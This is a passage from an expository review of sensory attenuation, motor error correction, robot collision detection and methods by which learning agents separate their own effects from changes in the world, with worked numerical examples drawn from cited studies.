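People also respond less to sensations they cause themselves, an effect called sensory attenuation. A comparator explains this by subtracting the predicted sensation from the actual one, but Eckert, Fuehrer and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling sensory attenuation as Bayesian causal inference across two datasets*, point out two findings that do not fit this explanation. A touch on a moving arm feels weaker even when an experimenter delivers it, and the weakening can begin up to 400 milliseconds before the arm moves.

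Their alternative is that the brain infers the likely cause of a sensation and attenuates it if the cause seems internal. Let d be the mismatch between the predicted and the actual sensation. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the sensation is self-caused:

P(self | d) = P(self) p(d | self) / [P(self) p(d | self) + P(external) p(d | external)]

P(self) is the prior, the probability that the sensation is self-caused before the mismatch is known, and p(d | self) measures how well the mismatch fits a self-caused sensation. Suppose somebody presses a button that taps their other hand, and d is the gap between the expected and actual time of the tap. If the button caused the tap, d follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. If something else caused it, the tap is equally likely at any time within 500 milliseconds of the expected time. For a tap exactly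 on time, the two densities are 0.008 and 0.001 per millisecond. With a prior of 50%, the probability that the tap is self-caused is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.001), or 89%.

| Gap from the expected time | Probability self-caused, prior 50% | Probability self-caused, prior 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 89% | 99% |
| 100 ms | 52% | 91% |
| 150 ms | 8% | 44% |

If the brain weakened sensations by up to half, in proportion to this probability, then with the 50% prior a tap that came on time would feel 56% as strong as one from an outside source, and a tap 150 milliseconds off would feel 96% as strong. With the higher prior, the person would still think the button caused most taps that were 100 milliseconds off, including some that came from elsewhere.

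Eckert and colleagues fitted models of this kind to two earlier experiments. In one, 32 people stroked a finger across a textured object and reported whether they had felt a brief vibration from a device on the finger. They missed more of these vibrations when moving, especially predictable ones. The model divides the stroke into 10-millisecond steps and infers at each step whether the cause of the sensation is internal, external or absent. If a vibration resembles what the stroke itself should produce, the model tends to wrongly label it internal and miss it, as people do.

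In the other experiment, 23 people watched a video of a hand while they moved a handle or a machine moved it for them. The video lagged by up to 417 milliseconds, and people were worse at noticing the lag when they made the movement themselves. Here the model compares the probability that the felt and seen movements have one common cause with the probability that they have separate causes. It matched people's answers well in both experiments. But Eckert and colleagues fitted its parameters to each participant, and their benchmark was the same kind of model with uninformed parameters. The results show that causal inference can produce these patterns, but they don't rule out that a well-tuned comparator could too.

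### A network that developed attenuation

Causal inference requires learning which sensations go with which actions. Idei, Ohata and colleagues (2022), in *Emergence of sensory attenuation based upon the free-energy principle*, asked whether attenuation could develop from experience in a simulated robot. The robot sensed its joint angles and the position of a red object. In half the training sequences the object moved with the robot's hand, and in the other half it moved independently. The hand made the same movements in both halves.

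A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one time step to the next, learned to predict these sensations. It had a sensory level, an association level that combined the senses, and an executive level that represented the overall situation. Training reduced both the prediction error and the distance between the network's estimates before and after each new sensation. At each level, the network also learned how confident to be in the estimates it made before each sensation. A confident estimate changes little when a prediction turns out wrong.

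Idei and colleagues trained ten networks from different starting points. Early in training, the sensory level's response grew both when the object moved with the hand and when it moved independently. Later the response shrank when the object moved with the hand, and in the finished networks it was significantly smaller than when the object moved independently. One cause can explain both the hand's motion and the object's, so the association level could represent them together, leaving little for the sensory level to process. When the object stopped following the hand partway through a test, the executive level changed state and the sensory response grew again.

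Accurate prediction was not enough to produce attenuation. When Idei and colleagues made the sensory level's advance estimates less binding, the networks predicted their training data better but attenuated less. Removing units from the association or executive level also weakened attenuation.

The network learned from recordings that people made by moving a physical robot with their hands, so it never caused the object to move during training. It learned that the object and the robot's hand moved together, and it would presumably also attenuate the sight of an object that somebody else moved in step with the hand.

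## Correcting movement when the cause of an error is uncertain

A person reaches for a cup and their hand lands 3 centimetres to the right of it. If they have just put on a heavy watch, the same motor command will miss again, so they should change it. If somebody bumped their elbow, the same command will work next time, and a corrected one would send the hand too far left. Or the miss may have come from motor noise, the random variation in how muscles carry out a command. Fully correcting for noise after every reach would make the typical error about 41% larger than ignoring it, because each new error would combine the new noise with the reversed noise of the previous reach.

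### How much to learn from one miss

Bayesian models of motor learning give a rule for deciding how much to change after a miss:

correction = P × K × e

Here e is the observed error, P is the probability that it has a cause worth correcting for, and K is the share of the error to correct if it does. K is less than 1 because the observation is uncertain. If changes worth correcting for typically have size σ_r and the observation has uncertainty σ_v, then K = σ_r²/(σ_r² + σ_v²). If σ_r is 4 degrees and σ_v is 2 degrees, K is 16/20, or 0.8.

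The neuroscientists Kunlin Wei and Konrad Kording applied this idea to reaching in 2009. In their model, P is the probability that the error is relevant to the person's own motor commands, and it falls as the error outgrows the person's normal scatter. Suppose K is 0.5 and relevant and irrelevant misses are equally common. Suppose also that relevant misses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, while irrelevant ones are equally likely anywhere within 20 centimetres on either side. A miss of 1 centimetre is then 88% likely to be relevant, and the person should correct by 0.44 centimetres. A miss of 4 centimetres is 52% likely to be relevant, and the person should correct by about 1 centimetre. For a miss of 8 centimetres, the correction is close to zero, because something else almost certainly caused the miss.

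Wei and Kording had people reach for a target while the cursor that showed the hand's position was off by a random amount. Corrections on the next reach grew less than proportionally with the error. *Sensitivity to prediction error in reach adaptation* (2012) also reports that people learn relatively less from large errors than from small ones, in an experiment that disturbed both what they saw and what they felt. But corrections could level off without any inference about causes, because people see a cursor less precisely when it is far from the target and so give the error less weight.

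Kim, Chua and Hu (2025), in *Causal inference, prediction and state estimation in sensorimotor learning*, studied how people correct errors too small for their size to reveal the cause. Sixteen adults slid a stylus across a tablet towards a target 9 centimetres away, seeing only a cursor on a screen and not their hand. On every other reach, the experimenters either left the cursor alone or rotated its path by 2 or 4 degrees to one side, about as much as people's reaches naturally vary. The next reach shifted by about 0.6 degrees in the opposite direction for each degree of rotation, but by only about 0.02 degrees, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for each degree of the person's own error.

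To separate motor noise from a rotation of the cursor, the brain seems to predict where the command actually sent the hand, including the noise, and not just where the person meant to send it. If the hand goes 1 degree to the right and the cursor moves 3, the prediction accounts for 1 degree and the remaining 2 degrees are the rotation. This is again a comparator, with an unusually precise forward model.

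In Wei and Kording's model, people correct the errors they believe are their own, while in Kim and colleagues' model they correct the errors they believe came from outside. Kim and colleagues' model fitted all 16 participants better, but Wei and Kording's was built for errors of roughly 4 to 58 degrees. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a much simpler rule, correcting a fixed fraction of the rotation, would produce the same behaviour. Their data are therefore stronger evidence that people separate the two kinds of error than that they do so by Bayesian inference.

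The models seem to conflict because each uses the source of an error to decide whether to correct it, but a correction helps the next reach only if the cause is still there. Lasting causes can be external, such as a heavy watch, or internal, such as muscle fatigue. Brief causes can also be either, such as a bump or motor noise. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, an undisturbed reach always followed a disturbed one, so correcting for a rotation made the next reach worse. After a rotation of 4 degrees, the hand went about 2.4 degrees too far the other way. People automatically corrected as if the rotation would last, presumably because a mismatch between hand and eye outside the laboratory seldom disappears after one movement.

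### The arm or the stone

When an error is worth correcting, the agent still has to decide which of its estimates to change. Berniker and Kording (2008), in *Estimating the sources of motor errors for adaptation and generalization*, use the example of a stone that falls short when someone throws it with their right hand. The person cannot tell from one throw whether the stone is heavier than expected or their right arm is weaker than expected. If the stone is heavier, they should throw it harder with either arm but leave other movements unchanged. If the right arm is weaker, they should put more effort into everything that arm does but leave the left arm's movements unchanged.

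Berniker and Kording simulated a two-jointed arm whose controller used a Kalman filter, an algorithm that updates its estimates of hidden quantities after each observation. The filter estimated properties of the body, such as the limb's inertia, and of the world, such as an outside force on the hand. One adjustable parameter set how variable the world was relative to the body in the filter's model, and a value of 0.4 fitted best.

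When two properties could explain an error equally well, a Kalman filter divides the error between them in proportion to the square of its uncertainty about each. If its uncertainty about the world is 0.4 times its uncertainty about the body, the ratio of body to world is 1 to 0.16, so about 86% of the error is assigned to the body. If a throw falls 10% short, the filter initially assigns 8.6 percentage points to the arm and 1.4 to the stone. Only the 1.4 points assigned to the stone carry over to throws with the left arm.

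Berniker and Kording compared this model with published experiments. In one, people reached for targets inside a rotating room, where the rotation pushed their moving arm sideways. They learned to compensate, and after the room stopped, their other, unpractised arm reached slightly off to one side. The model's paths differed from the measured ones by 3.8 millimetres, compared with 16.7 for a version that attributed errors only to the body and 10.0 for one that attributed them only to the world. The advantage was much smaller for an experiment with a weight strapped to the forearm, where the error was 16.5 millimetres for the full model, 23.5 for the body-only version and 17.3 for the world-only version. Berniker and Kording also chose the value of 0.4 to fit these experiments, and had to simulate a room rotating at five times the real speed because their simulated arm was too stiff to respond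 otherwise.

More direct support comes from an experiment in which people moved a robotic handle that pushed on their hand. After they adapted and let go of the handle, their reaches still erred in the direction opposite to the push, though by less than when they held it. Berniker and Kording's explanation is that people had attributed part of the error to their own arm, which had never changed, and kept only that part of the correction after letting go. *Estimating the Relevance of World Disturbances* describes a later version of the model that changes its estimate of the world only in proportion to the probability that the disturbance is present, so it can store what it learned about the handle and use it again later.

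How people attribute errors to their body or to the object is less certain than the model implies. Kong, Zhou and colleagues noted nine years later, in *Credit assignment between body and object probed by an object transportation task* (2017), that there was little behavioural evidence on the question.

### Correcting without knowing the cause

Learning from an error depends on its cause because learning affects later movements, but an agent can often correct a movement in progress without knowing the cause. A car's cruise control, for example, measures the car's speed and increases the engine's torque whenever the speed is below the set value. Suppose a hill would slow the car by d if the engine did not respond, and the engine makes up g kilometres per hour for every 1 by which the car is too slow. The car then slows by d/(1 + g), by the same algebra as the fly's reflex. If d is 20 kilometres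 per hour and g is 19, the car slows by only 1 kilometre per hour. A headwind or a dragging brake of the same strength would also slow it by 1, and the controller can correct for all three without distinguishing between them.

Powers argues in *The Reafference Principle and Control Theory* that von Holst came close to discovering this kind of control. Von Holst had noticed that a fish can hold its body at an unusual angle and that its reflexes return it to that angle after a disturbance. In Powers's reading, the brain's command sets the angle the fish should sense, and the difference between that and the sensed angle drives the muscles. Von Holst instead thought the difference went up to higher centres as information about the world.

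Hershberger (1998), in *Control Systems With A Priori Intentions Register Environmental Disturbances A Posteriori*, argues that if a controller cancels a disturbance, its output must mirror the disturbance, so a copy of the command provides information about the world rather than about the agent's own effects. A scanning tunnelling microscope works this way. It moves a fine needle across a surface and raises or lowers it to keep the electric current between them constant, so the record of the needle's height is a picture of the surface. But the output mirrors only the total disturbance. The extra torque from a car's engine doesn't show whether the car is climbing a hill or has a dragging brake, and the microscope's picture is reliable only because little else affects the current.

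Hershberger goes further and calls the efference-copy hypothesis "fatally flawed". He argues that an agent can't learn what its commands do to its senses because it only ever senses the total, which includes the effects of the world. The electric fish described earlier is a good counterexample, because it learns a usable prediction from that total alone. Hershberger also cites the experiments that found no sign that house flies distinguish self-caused motion from other motion, but the later replay experiments showed that fruit flies do.

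Feedback also works badly when it arrives late. According to *Decreased Temporal Sensorimotor Adaptation Due to Perturbation-Induced Measurement Noise*, the brain takes around 150 milliseconds to process visual feedback during a movement. The reaches in Kim and colleagues' experiment lasted about 365 milliseconds. Suppose a push displaces the hand at the start of such a reach, and the hand then corrects at a speed proportional to the error 150 milliseconds earlier. The fastest correction that never overshoots leaves about half of the displacement at the end of the reach. A stronger correction overshoots because the hand keeps responding to an error it has already removed. To do better, the nervous system has to predict reafference, in this case how much of the error its recent commands will correct.

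Correcting an error and learning from it can also overlap. *A Very Fast Time Scale of Human Motor Adaptation* reports that people's corrections to an unexpected force improved within a single movement, in 500 milliseconds or less. The nervous system seems to update its model of the arm during the movement, so it may have to act on a guess about the cause of the error before the movement ends.

### A robot that dazzles itself

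In the cruise-control example, the sensor reports the speed correctly and the controller only has to decide how to respond. The problem is harder when an agent's own actions corrupt its sensors. *Embodiment enables non-predictive ways of coping with self-caused sensory stimuli* (Garner and Egbert, 2022) describes a simulated robot with two wheels and two light sensors that had to approach a lamp and stay near it. Each motor interfered with the light sensor on its own side, so the sensor's reading was an equal mixture of the real light and a signal that depended on the motor. Because the two were added together, a controller could have removed the interference perfectly by predicting it and subtracting it.

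A small neural network controlled the robot. A genetic algorithm started with 50 networks, paired them at random and replaced the worse of each pair with a slightly altered copy of the better. It first produced networks that reached the lamp when there was no interference. Garner and Egbert then continued the process under three kinds of interference, and none of the best networks solved the problem by predicting and subtracting.

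| What the motor added to the sensor on its side | How the robot coped |
|---|---|
| A constant signal whenever the motor ran above half power | It drove slowly enough to avoid nearly all the interference, or kept the sensor facing the lamp clear and let the other motor run fast |
| A signal that grew with the square of the motor's power | It ran one motor gently and used the other in bursts that coincided with the lamp coming into view, so the interference strengthened the real signal |
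| A wave that oscillated faster the harder the motor worked | It relied on the light changing much more slowly than the wave, and moved in ways that made the difference larger |

Some of the robots came to depend on the interference. When Garner and Egbert removed it from the robot that had evolved with the squared signal, the robot reached the lamp from only 2 of 12 starting arrangements. The robot also partly controlled the lamp's signal by choosing when to turn towards the lamp and how quickly to pass it. An agent that can shape both signals can make them easy to tell apart, or act so that it doesn't need to tell them apart.

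The experiment shows that this task can be done without prediction, but not that prediction would do worse. The robot slowed down under the threshold interference, and Garner and Egbert say that a network that subtracted the interference and kept its speed should have scored higher. The search started from networks that already worked without interference, so a small change in how the robot drove may have been easier to find than a new predictive circuit. The robot could also let the interference strengthen the signal because it only had to stay near the lamp. This would not have worked if it had to report how bright the lamp was.

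### Detecting a push without a touch sensor

A feedback controller that cancels every disturbance becomes dangerous when the disturbance is a person. If someone blocks a robot arm's path, the arm falls behind its intended position and the controller pushes harder. The robot should stop or give way instead, so in this case it must detect that something outside it caused the error.

Robots can often detect contact from their motors and joint sensors alone. A common method is the momentum observer, which the roboticists Alessandro De Luca and Raffaella Mattone developed in the early 2000s. It compares the momentum that the robot's own motors should have produced with the momentum the arm actually has. For a single joint, let p be the momentum, which is the joint's inertia times its speed. Let τ be the motor's torque minus whatever gravity and friction take up. The observer's output r is

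r(t) = L [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫ (τ + r) dt ]

where the integral runs from time 0 to t, and L is a number the engineer chooses. If τ_ext is the torque from outside, the true momentum changes at the rate τ + τ_ext. Differentiating the equation then gives

dr/dt = L (τ_ext − r)

The output therefore moves towards the external torque and covers 63% of the gap in time 1/L. The calculation needs the joint's speed but not its acceleration, which is useful because computing acceleration from position readings amplifies their noise.

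Suppose a joint with an inertia of 0.5 kg·m² starts at rest. Its motor supplies 3 newton-metres, of which 2 hold the arm up against gravity. The remaining 1 should bring the joint to 0.04 radians per second after 20 milliseconds. But someone is pushing back with 5 newton-metres, so the joint is moving at 0.16 radians per second in the opposite direction. Its momentum is 0.1 kg·m²/s lower than it should be, which over 0.02 seconds corresponds to an outside torque of −5 newton-metres. With L at 50 per second, the observer's output is −3.2 newton-metres after 20 milliseconds and −4.75 after 60.

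If the robot stops whenever the output exceeds 2 newton-metres in either direction, it detects this push after about 10 milliseconds. It detects a push of 2.5 newton-metres after 32 milliseconds and never detects one of 1.9 newton-metres. A larger L shortens the lag but lets through more noise from the speed measurement, so the engineer has to raise the threshold.

A real arm has several joints whose movements affect one another, so the full equation has extra terms, but it still gives one output per joint. These outputs also help locate the contact. For example, a push on the forearm produces a torque at the shoulder and elbow but none at the wrist.

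The observer uses the torque the motors actually deliver, so it keeps working while the controller counteracts the disturbance. But like any comparator, it can't separate an outside push from an error in the robot's model of itself. If the arm picks up a 1-kilogram object half a metre from the joint and the software doesn't account for it, gravity adds 4.9 newton-metres, which looks almost the same as the person pushing with 5. Unmodelled friction in a worn bearing has a similar effect. As with the arm and the stone, the robot can use timing as a clue, since a payload or a worn bearing lasts while a collision usually starts suddenly and ends. It could gradually add any lasting torque to its model of the arm, but then the push of someone who leaned on the arm for long enough would become part of the model too, like the rock beside the electric fish.

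## Comparing an action with doing nothing

A model that learns only from what follows an agent's commands also absorbs whatever else was going on at the time. The walking robot RunBot, for example, learned gravity as if it were part of its own stride, because all its training data came from walking. To avoid this, an agent can also learn what happens when it gives no command. Wilkins and Stathis build their method on this comparison. It requires a null action, an action chosen to stand for doing nothing, such as pressing no button in a video game. They define the reafferent effect of an action a, when the agent observes x, as

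E[X′(a) | x] − E[X′(∅) | x]

X′(a) is the next observation if the agent takes action a, ∅ is the null action (doing nothing), and E[… | x] is the average over possible next observations, given the current observation x. The exafferent effect is the change from x to the average next observation if the agent does nothing.

A comparator attributes whatever it fails to predict to the world. Wilkins and Stathis instead have the agent predict the world's contribution too, and treat any remaining error as a fault in the model that more training should reduce. However, the agent can never observe both terms in the formula, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference.

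### Moving into a space that may not be free

Wilkins and Stathis illustrate the definition with an agent that tries to move one space forward. Its position increases by 1 if the space is free and stays the same if something is in the way. Suppose the space is free 70% of the time. Doing nothing never changes the position, so the average effect of trying to move is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

No single attempt moves the agent by 0.7, though. The agent can see whether the space is free, and the formula above takes this into account, so the effect is 1 when the space is free and 0 when it isn't. Wilkins and Stathis call the average "essentially useless" when effects vary this much. In a video game, averaging the "up" button's effect on each pixel over every frame would produce only a blur.

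In this example doing nothing changes nothing, so the subtraction makes no difference. It would matter if the agent stood on a conveyor belt that carried it 2 spaces forward at every step. Trying to move would then change its position by 3 or by 2, and doing nothing would change it by 2. After the subtraction, the effect of trying to move would still be 1 or 0.

The agent can estimate the effect only as specifically as its observation allows. If it could not see whether the space was free, x would be the same in both cases and its best estimate would again be 0.7.

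### One forward model, used twice

In practice an agent has to estimate these effects from experience. Wilkins and Stathis train a neural network f that takes an observation and an action and predicts the change in the observation. Training repeats the following steps, in several copies of the environment at once:

1. The agent observes x, chooses an action a, takes it and observes x′. The total change is x′ − x.
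2. The network predicts the change for the null action, f(x, ∅). This is the estimate of the exafferent effect.
3. The network predicts the change for the action the agent took. Subtracting the previous prediction gives the estimate of the reafferent effect, f(x, a) − f(x, ∅).
4. The program adds the two estimates, compares the sum with the total change, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error.

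The two estimates look as if they separate the causes during training, but a line of algebra shows that they don't. The error in step 4 is

[f(x, a) − f(x, ∅)] + f(x, ∅) − (x′ − x) = f(x, a) − (x′ − x)

The null prediction cancels out, which leaves the error of an ordinary forward model. Training without steps 2 and 3 would therefore give the same result. The method separates the action's effects from other changes only by running the trained network twice, once with the action and once with the null action, so its accuracy depends on how well the network has learned to predict what happens when the agent does nothing.

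Suppose a steady wind bends a branch by 3 centimetres and a push from the agent adds 4. One network predicts 7 for pushing and 3 for doing nothing, and the difference between them is the agent's true effect, 4 centimetres. Another predicts 7 for pushing and 0 for doing nothing, so the agent's effect appears to be all 7. Both networks predict correctly whenever the agent pushes, so the second network's error can show up only on steps when the agent does nothing.

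The agent therefore has to do nothing from time to time in situations similar to those in which it acts. An agent in a driving game that always steers away from oncoming cars never finds out what would happen if it didn't. The network can still predict the outcome, but it has to extrapolate from other situations.

A good estimate of the reafferent effect also improves the comparator. Suppose a gust bends the branch by 6 centimetres instead of 3 while the agent pushes, so the branch moves 10 in total. An ordinary forward model predicts 7, and subtracting this from 10 leaves a residual of 3. Subtracting only the reafferent effect, 4, leaves 6, the wind's full effect. Wilkins and Stathis asked how a forward model could learn only the agent's own part when the agent experiences only the mixture. Their answer is that the model learns the mixture and also learns the world's part from moments when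 the agent does nothing.

*Learning to Identify Bugs in Video Games* (Wilkins, 2023), the doctoral thesis that extends this work, includes a small test with known answers. A number x starts anywhere between 0 and 2, and the world replaces it with x², which changes it by 1/3 on average. The agent can do nothing, or add or subtract a random amount that averages 1. After 1,000 observations, the network estimated the average effect of adding as 0.951 (the true value is 1), of subtracting as −1.015 (the true value is −1), and of the world as 0.317. The test was easy because the agent chose its actions at random and their average effect did not depend on x.

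Some software lets an agent make this comparison without any learning. Wilkins notes that if a program can save and restore the exact state of a game, it can do nothing, record the result, go back, and then take the action. Many games do not support this, and it is impossible in the physical world.

### Gravity, traffic and a rotating platform

Wilkins and Stathis tested the method in three simulated environments. The simplest is Cartpole, in which a cart with a pole hinged on top moves along a track. The agent can push the cart left, push it right or apply no force, and it observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and speed of rotation. The network recovered both the changes caused by the agent and those caused by the world, and it attributed the constant pull of gravity to the world. It also learned that a push immediately changes only the speeds, since in this simulator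 the position and angle change a step later.

Wilkins and Stathis complained that RunBot wasn't ready for Mars, and this result doesn't mean that the Cartpole agent would be. The network would still predict that a pole falls as fast as on Earth when the agent does nothing. But in Cartpole the effects of the push and gravity add together within a step, so the estimated effect of a push would remain correct. The agent would only have to relearn what happens when it does nothing.

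The second environment was the Atari game Freeway, in which the agent is a chicken trying to cross a busy road. It can move forward, move back or stay still, and it sees only the pixels on the screen. Although the network was not told which pixels were the chicken, the estimated reafferent effect showed changes around the chicken, and the estimated exafferent effect showed the moving cars.

The third imitates the experiments on monkeys in rotating chairs described earlier. The agent stands in a three-dimensional scene among cubes that move up and down, and can turn its view left or right or hold it still. In one version it also stands on a platform that turns at random. If the agent turns 5 degrees to the left while the platform turns 5 degrees to the right, the two turns cancel and the view hardly changes. The network still predicted two opposite shifts, one from the agent's turn and one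 from the platform's. But it could predict the platform's turn from the platform's colour, which Wilkins and Stathis compare to the whirr of a motor. Without such a clue, and with left and right turns equally likely, the best prediction for doing nothing would be an average of the two.

Wilkins and Stathis point out that their method would also handle the case of the pressed eye correctly. An agent whose actions included pressing on its camera would learn that the image jumps after the press but not after the null action, and would treat the jump as an effect of its own action.

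The results show that the method can work, but not how well it compares with other methods. Wilkins and Stathis present the Freeway and platform results as sample images, without an overall error rate or results from another method. All three environments are also fairly predictable.

### Looking for a broken door

Wilkins developed the method to find bugs in video games. If a player opens a door and then closes it in a working game, the screen should look the same as before, and a program could check this automatically. But if a goblin walks past in the meantime, the screen will differ even though the door works. Wilkins therefore checks only the player's own (reafferent) effects, which should add up to zero if the actions are opposites.

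He tried this in a small grid world where a line constantly scanned down the screen. The check correctly ignored the line. It raised an alarm when the agent tried to walk through the edge of the play area, because that step had no effect while the opposite step did. The developer has to decide whether this is a bug.

A related check detects controls that have stopped responding. The program tries every action in turn and raises an alarm if none has an effect. Measuring the total change on the screen would not reveal the failure, because the rest of the game keeps moving.

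The check for opposite actions failed in the scene with the cubes. Turning left and then right brings the view back, but the cubes have moved, so the second turn changes different pixels from the first. The effect of the agent's turn depends on what else is happening in the world, and subtracting the changes caused by the world from the image does not remove this dependence.

### A sail, a captain and a drone

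The dependence violates the assumption that the world contributes the same amount whatever the agent does, which Wilkins and Stathis call parallel trends.

Suppose a boat drifts 1 metre in a given wind with its sail lowered and 5 metres with its sail raised. The method attributes 4 metres to raising the sail and 1 metre to the wind. Raising the sail did add 4 metres, but the wind pushed the boat the whole way, and in calm weather raising the sail would have had no effect. If the wind were twice as strong and the boat moved twice as far in both cases, raising the sail would add 8 metres. An agent can learn how the effect depends on the wind if it observes the wind. Otherwise, it will learn an average effect that is wrong in most weather.

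*DWM* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the world's effect in the same way and states that the split is a modelling choice. The action's effect is whatever is left after subtracting the world's effect, so it includes any interaction between the two. In the boat example, the extra 4 metres from the wind therefore count as part of the action's effect.

The method also assumes that there are no hidden confounders, which here means that the agent chooses its actions using only the observation x that the model also receives. Suppose it is windy half the time, and a captain raises the sail only when there is wind. The log records the boat's position but not the wind. In the log, the boat moves 5 metres whenever the sail is up and 0 whenever it is down, so the estimated effect is 5 metres. The true effect is 4 metres in the wind and 0 in calm weather, or 2 on average. If the captain decided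 at random whether to raise the sail, the estimate would match this average. An agent with a memory can also bias the estimate if it acts on something it saw earlier that is no longer in x.

The measured effect also depends on which action counts as doing nothing. In many environments the choice is natural, and Wilkins and Stathis suggest the action that uses the least energy. For a hovering drone, this would mean switching off the motors. The drone would then fall 4.9 metres in the first second, ignoring air resistance, so a drone that stayed in place would get credit for raising itself by 4.9 metres. If the null action is to keep the current motor speeds instead, hovering has no effect. Both choices are reasonable, but the first measures the effect of running the motors, while the second measures the effect of changing their speeds. Chess has no null action, since a player can't skip a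 turn.

An agent can't discover by itself that its supposed null action has an effect. Wilkins gives the example of a bug that makes a game character act when the player presses nothing. The estimated effect of the null action is f(x, ∅) − f(x, ∅), which is zero whatever the network has learned, so the agent would attribute the bug's effects to the world.

An agent that learns from video may not even be able to identify when the player did nothing. *CLAW* (2026) describes a system that infers an action from the difference between two frames. In Crafter, a survival game with day and night, the light changed during some of the steps on which the player did nothing. The system represented these steps as less similar to doing nothing because it treated the change in light as part of an action.

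The method also covers only one step. In Cartpole, it counts the speed the cart gained from an earlier push as exafferent, so a cart still rolling from the agent's push appears to move by itself. If the agent presses a lift button and the lift arrives 30 steps later, the button appears to do nothing. Wilkins and Stathis suggest comparing an action followed by null actions with null actions alone, but they leave this for later work.

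Even within a single step, the network predicts only an average. In another of Wilkins's grid worlds, something randomly pushes the agent north or south on half of the steps. When the agent moves east, the estimated effect is a strong mark to the east with faint marks to the north-east and south-east, although the agent always ends up in one place. After the step, a person could see that they had been pushed north and take that into account. The network can't simply take the next observation as an extra input, because there is no next observation for the imagined case of doing nothing.

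### Should the baseline be nothing or normal?

Some researchers reject doing nothing as the baseline. Corcoll and Vicente (2020), in *Disentangling causal effects for hierarchical reinforcement learning*, give the example of an agent that stands still while an enemy walks towards it. They argue that doing nothing has an effect here, because the agent loses part of its life. Using doing nothing as the baseline would make that effect zero by definition.

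One method compares the action with what would normally happen instead, an idea from Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock's work on causation. A forward model predicts the change that would follow each action the agent could take. The program then rounds these predictions to whole numbers and treats the most common change as the normal outcome, which serves as the baseline.

Suppose the agent can stay still or step in any of four directions, and it loses a life to the enemy only if it stays still. If the baseline is the most common change, which is no loss, staying still has an effect of −1 and each step has an effect of 0. If the baseline is doing nothing, staying still has an effect of 0 and each step has an effect of +1, a life saved.

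Wilkins and Stathis call the objection a "conceptual oversight". They accept that the agent loses something when it stands still, but they attribute the loss to the environment, in this case the enemy. This reply follows from their definition, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects that definition. But an agent that only has to choose its next action will choose the same one with either baseline, because both subtract the same number from the outcome of every action in a given situation. The gap between stepping aside and staying still is one life either way. The baseline matters when something depends on which outcome counts as zero effect, for example when an agent has to report what it changed or is penalized for its side effects.

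Using normality as the baseline can give the wrong effect for an action. Suppose four of an agent's five actions in a narrow corridor push a box forward by 1, and only staying still leaves it alone. The most common change is then 1, so pushing the box counts as having no effect and staying still counts as moving it back by 1. Corcoll and Vicente call their measure "far from ideal" and suggest that agents should learn what is normal from the context.

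### Averages, boxes and bombs

Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2022), in *Did I Do That?*, make a related proposal based on how people assign blame. They treat the average change over all actions as normal, and subtract it from the change that follows an action to get that action's effect. Averages are easier to learn than most common values, but they can assign an effect to an action that does nothing. Suppose an agent next to a box can stay still, step away or push, and only pushing moves the box, by 1. The average change is 1/3, so pushing gets an effect of 2/3 and staying still gets −1/3, as if it had moved the box backwards.

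Another option is to ask whether any other action would have changed the outcome. Corcoll and Vicente start from a definition that compares the world in which the agent took an action with one in which it did not, without specifying what it does instead. If any alternative counts, the test attributes far too many effects to the agent. For example, when the agent steps away from a box, the box stays where it is, but it would have moved if the agent had pushed it, so stepping away "caused" the box to stay. By this test, every action affects everything within the agent's reach, so the test identifies what the agent could have influenced rather than what it did influence.

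| Action | Change in the box | Effect compared with doing nothing | Effect compared with the most common change | Effect compared with the average change | Would another action have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 | Yes |
| Step away | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 | Yes |
| Push | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | Yes |

Comparing an action with its alternatives, rather than with doing nothing, seems more attractive when an omission matters. Suppose a bomb is about to explode, and one of the agent's 18 actions would defuse it. If the agent stands by, it has no part in the explosion under the null baseline, but it is a cause under the any-alternative test. Under the average baseline, its share is 1/18, because the bomb explodes under 17 of the 18 actions. But this share depends on how many irrelevant actions there are. If a programmer added 18 buttons that did nothing,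 the share would fall to 1/36, although the agent's situation would be the same in every way that matters.

Corcoll and colleagues estimate the effects with what they call a controlled effect network, which has two branches. One branch, n, receives only the state s of the environment and estimates the normal change. The other, c, receives the state and the action and estimates the controlled effect. Their sum should match the observed change:

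n(s) + c(s, a) ≈ s′ − s

Training the sum alone would not be enough, because adding 5 to one branch and subtracting 5 from the other leaves the sum the same. The split becomes definite if the normal branch also has to predict the observed change by itself. It doesn't know which action the agent took, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, and the other branch has to supply the difference. This makes the loss a sum of two squared errors:

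loss = [n(s) + c(s, a) − (s′ − s)]² + [n(s) − (s′ − s)]²

In the box example, if the agent tried all three actions equally often, n would settle at 1/3, and c would settle at 2/3 for pushing and −1/3 for the other two.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model that doesn't receive the action averages over the behaviour in its data. Suppose a push moves a box by 1, and the agent pushed the box 90% of the time it stood beside it. The model would then predict a change of 0.9, so the measured effect would be only 0.1 for pushing and −0.9 for staying still. As the agent got better at pushing boxes, the measured effect of each push would shrink. The null baseline avoids this problem, as long as the agent still does nothing often enough for the network to learn what happens then.

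Corcoll and colleagues tested the network in a range of environments and found that it identified controlled effects more accurately than two leading methods that learn what the agent controls by predicting its actions.

### Does separating the effects help an agent act?

Corcoll and Vicente's experiments suggest that separating an agent's own effects from other changes helps when the agent sets itself goals to cause particular changes. Their agent learned to pick up a ball in a grid world that also contained demons. It counted a goal as achieved when the change in the world matched the change it was aiming for. If the demons also move, picking up the ball produces a different total change each time, so the match fails unless the demons' movements are removed from the total.

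When the demons stood still, an agent that used total changes learned faster than one that used only its own effects, because it did not have to train a forward model first. When the demons moved, the agent that used total changes did worse as their number grew, and with two or three it never learned to pick up the ball. The agent that used only its own effects did about equally well with any number of demons. The demons followed fixed routines, so their movements were easy to predict and subtract.

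The results for planning are less clear. Zhang and colleagues studied agents that plan by predicting the outcomes of many possible action sequences and choosing the best. These agents need to predict only the total change, not how much of it they caused. Even so, a standard model's success rate fell from 94% to 32% when the researchers added a steady motion that the agent didn't cause, such as gravity pulling a block sideways while the agent tried to push it into place.

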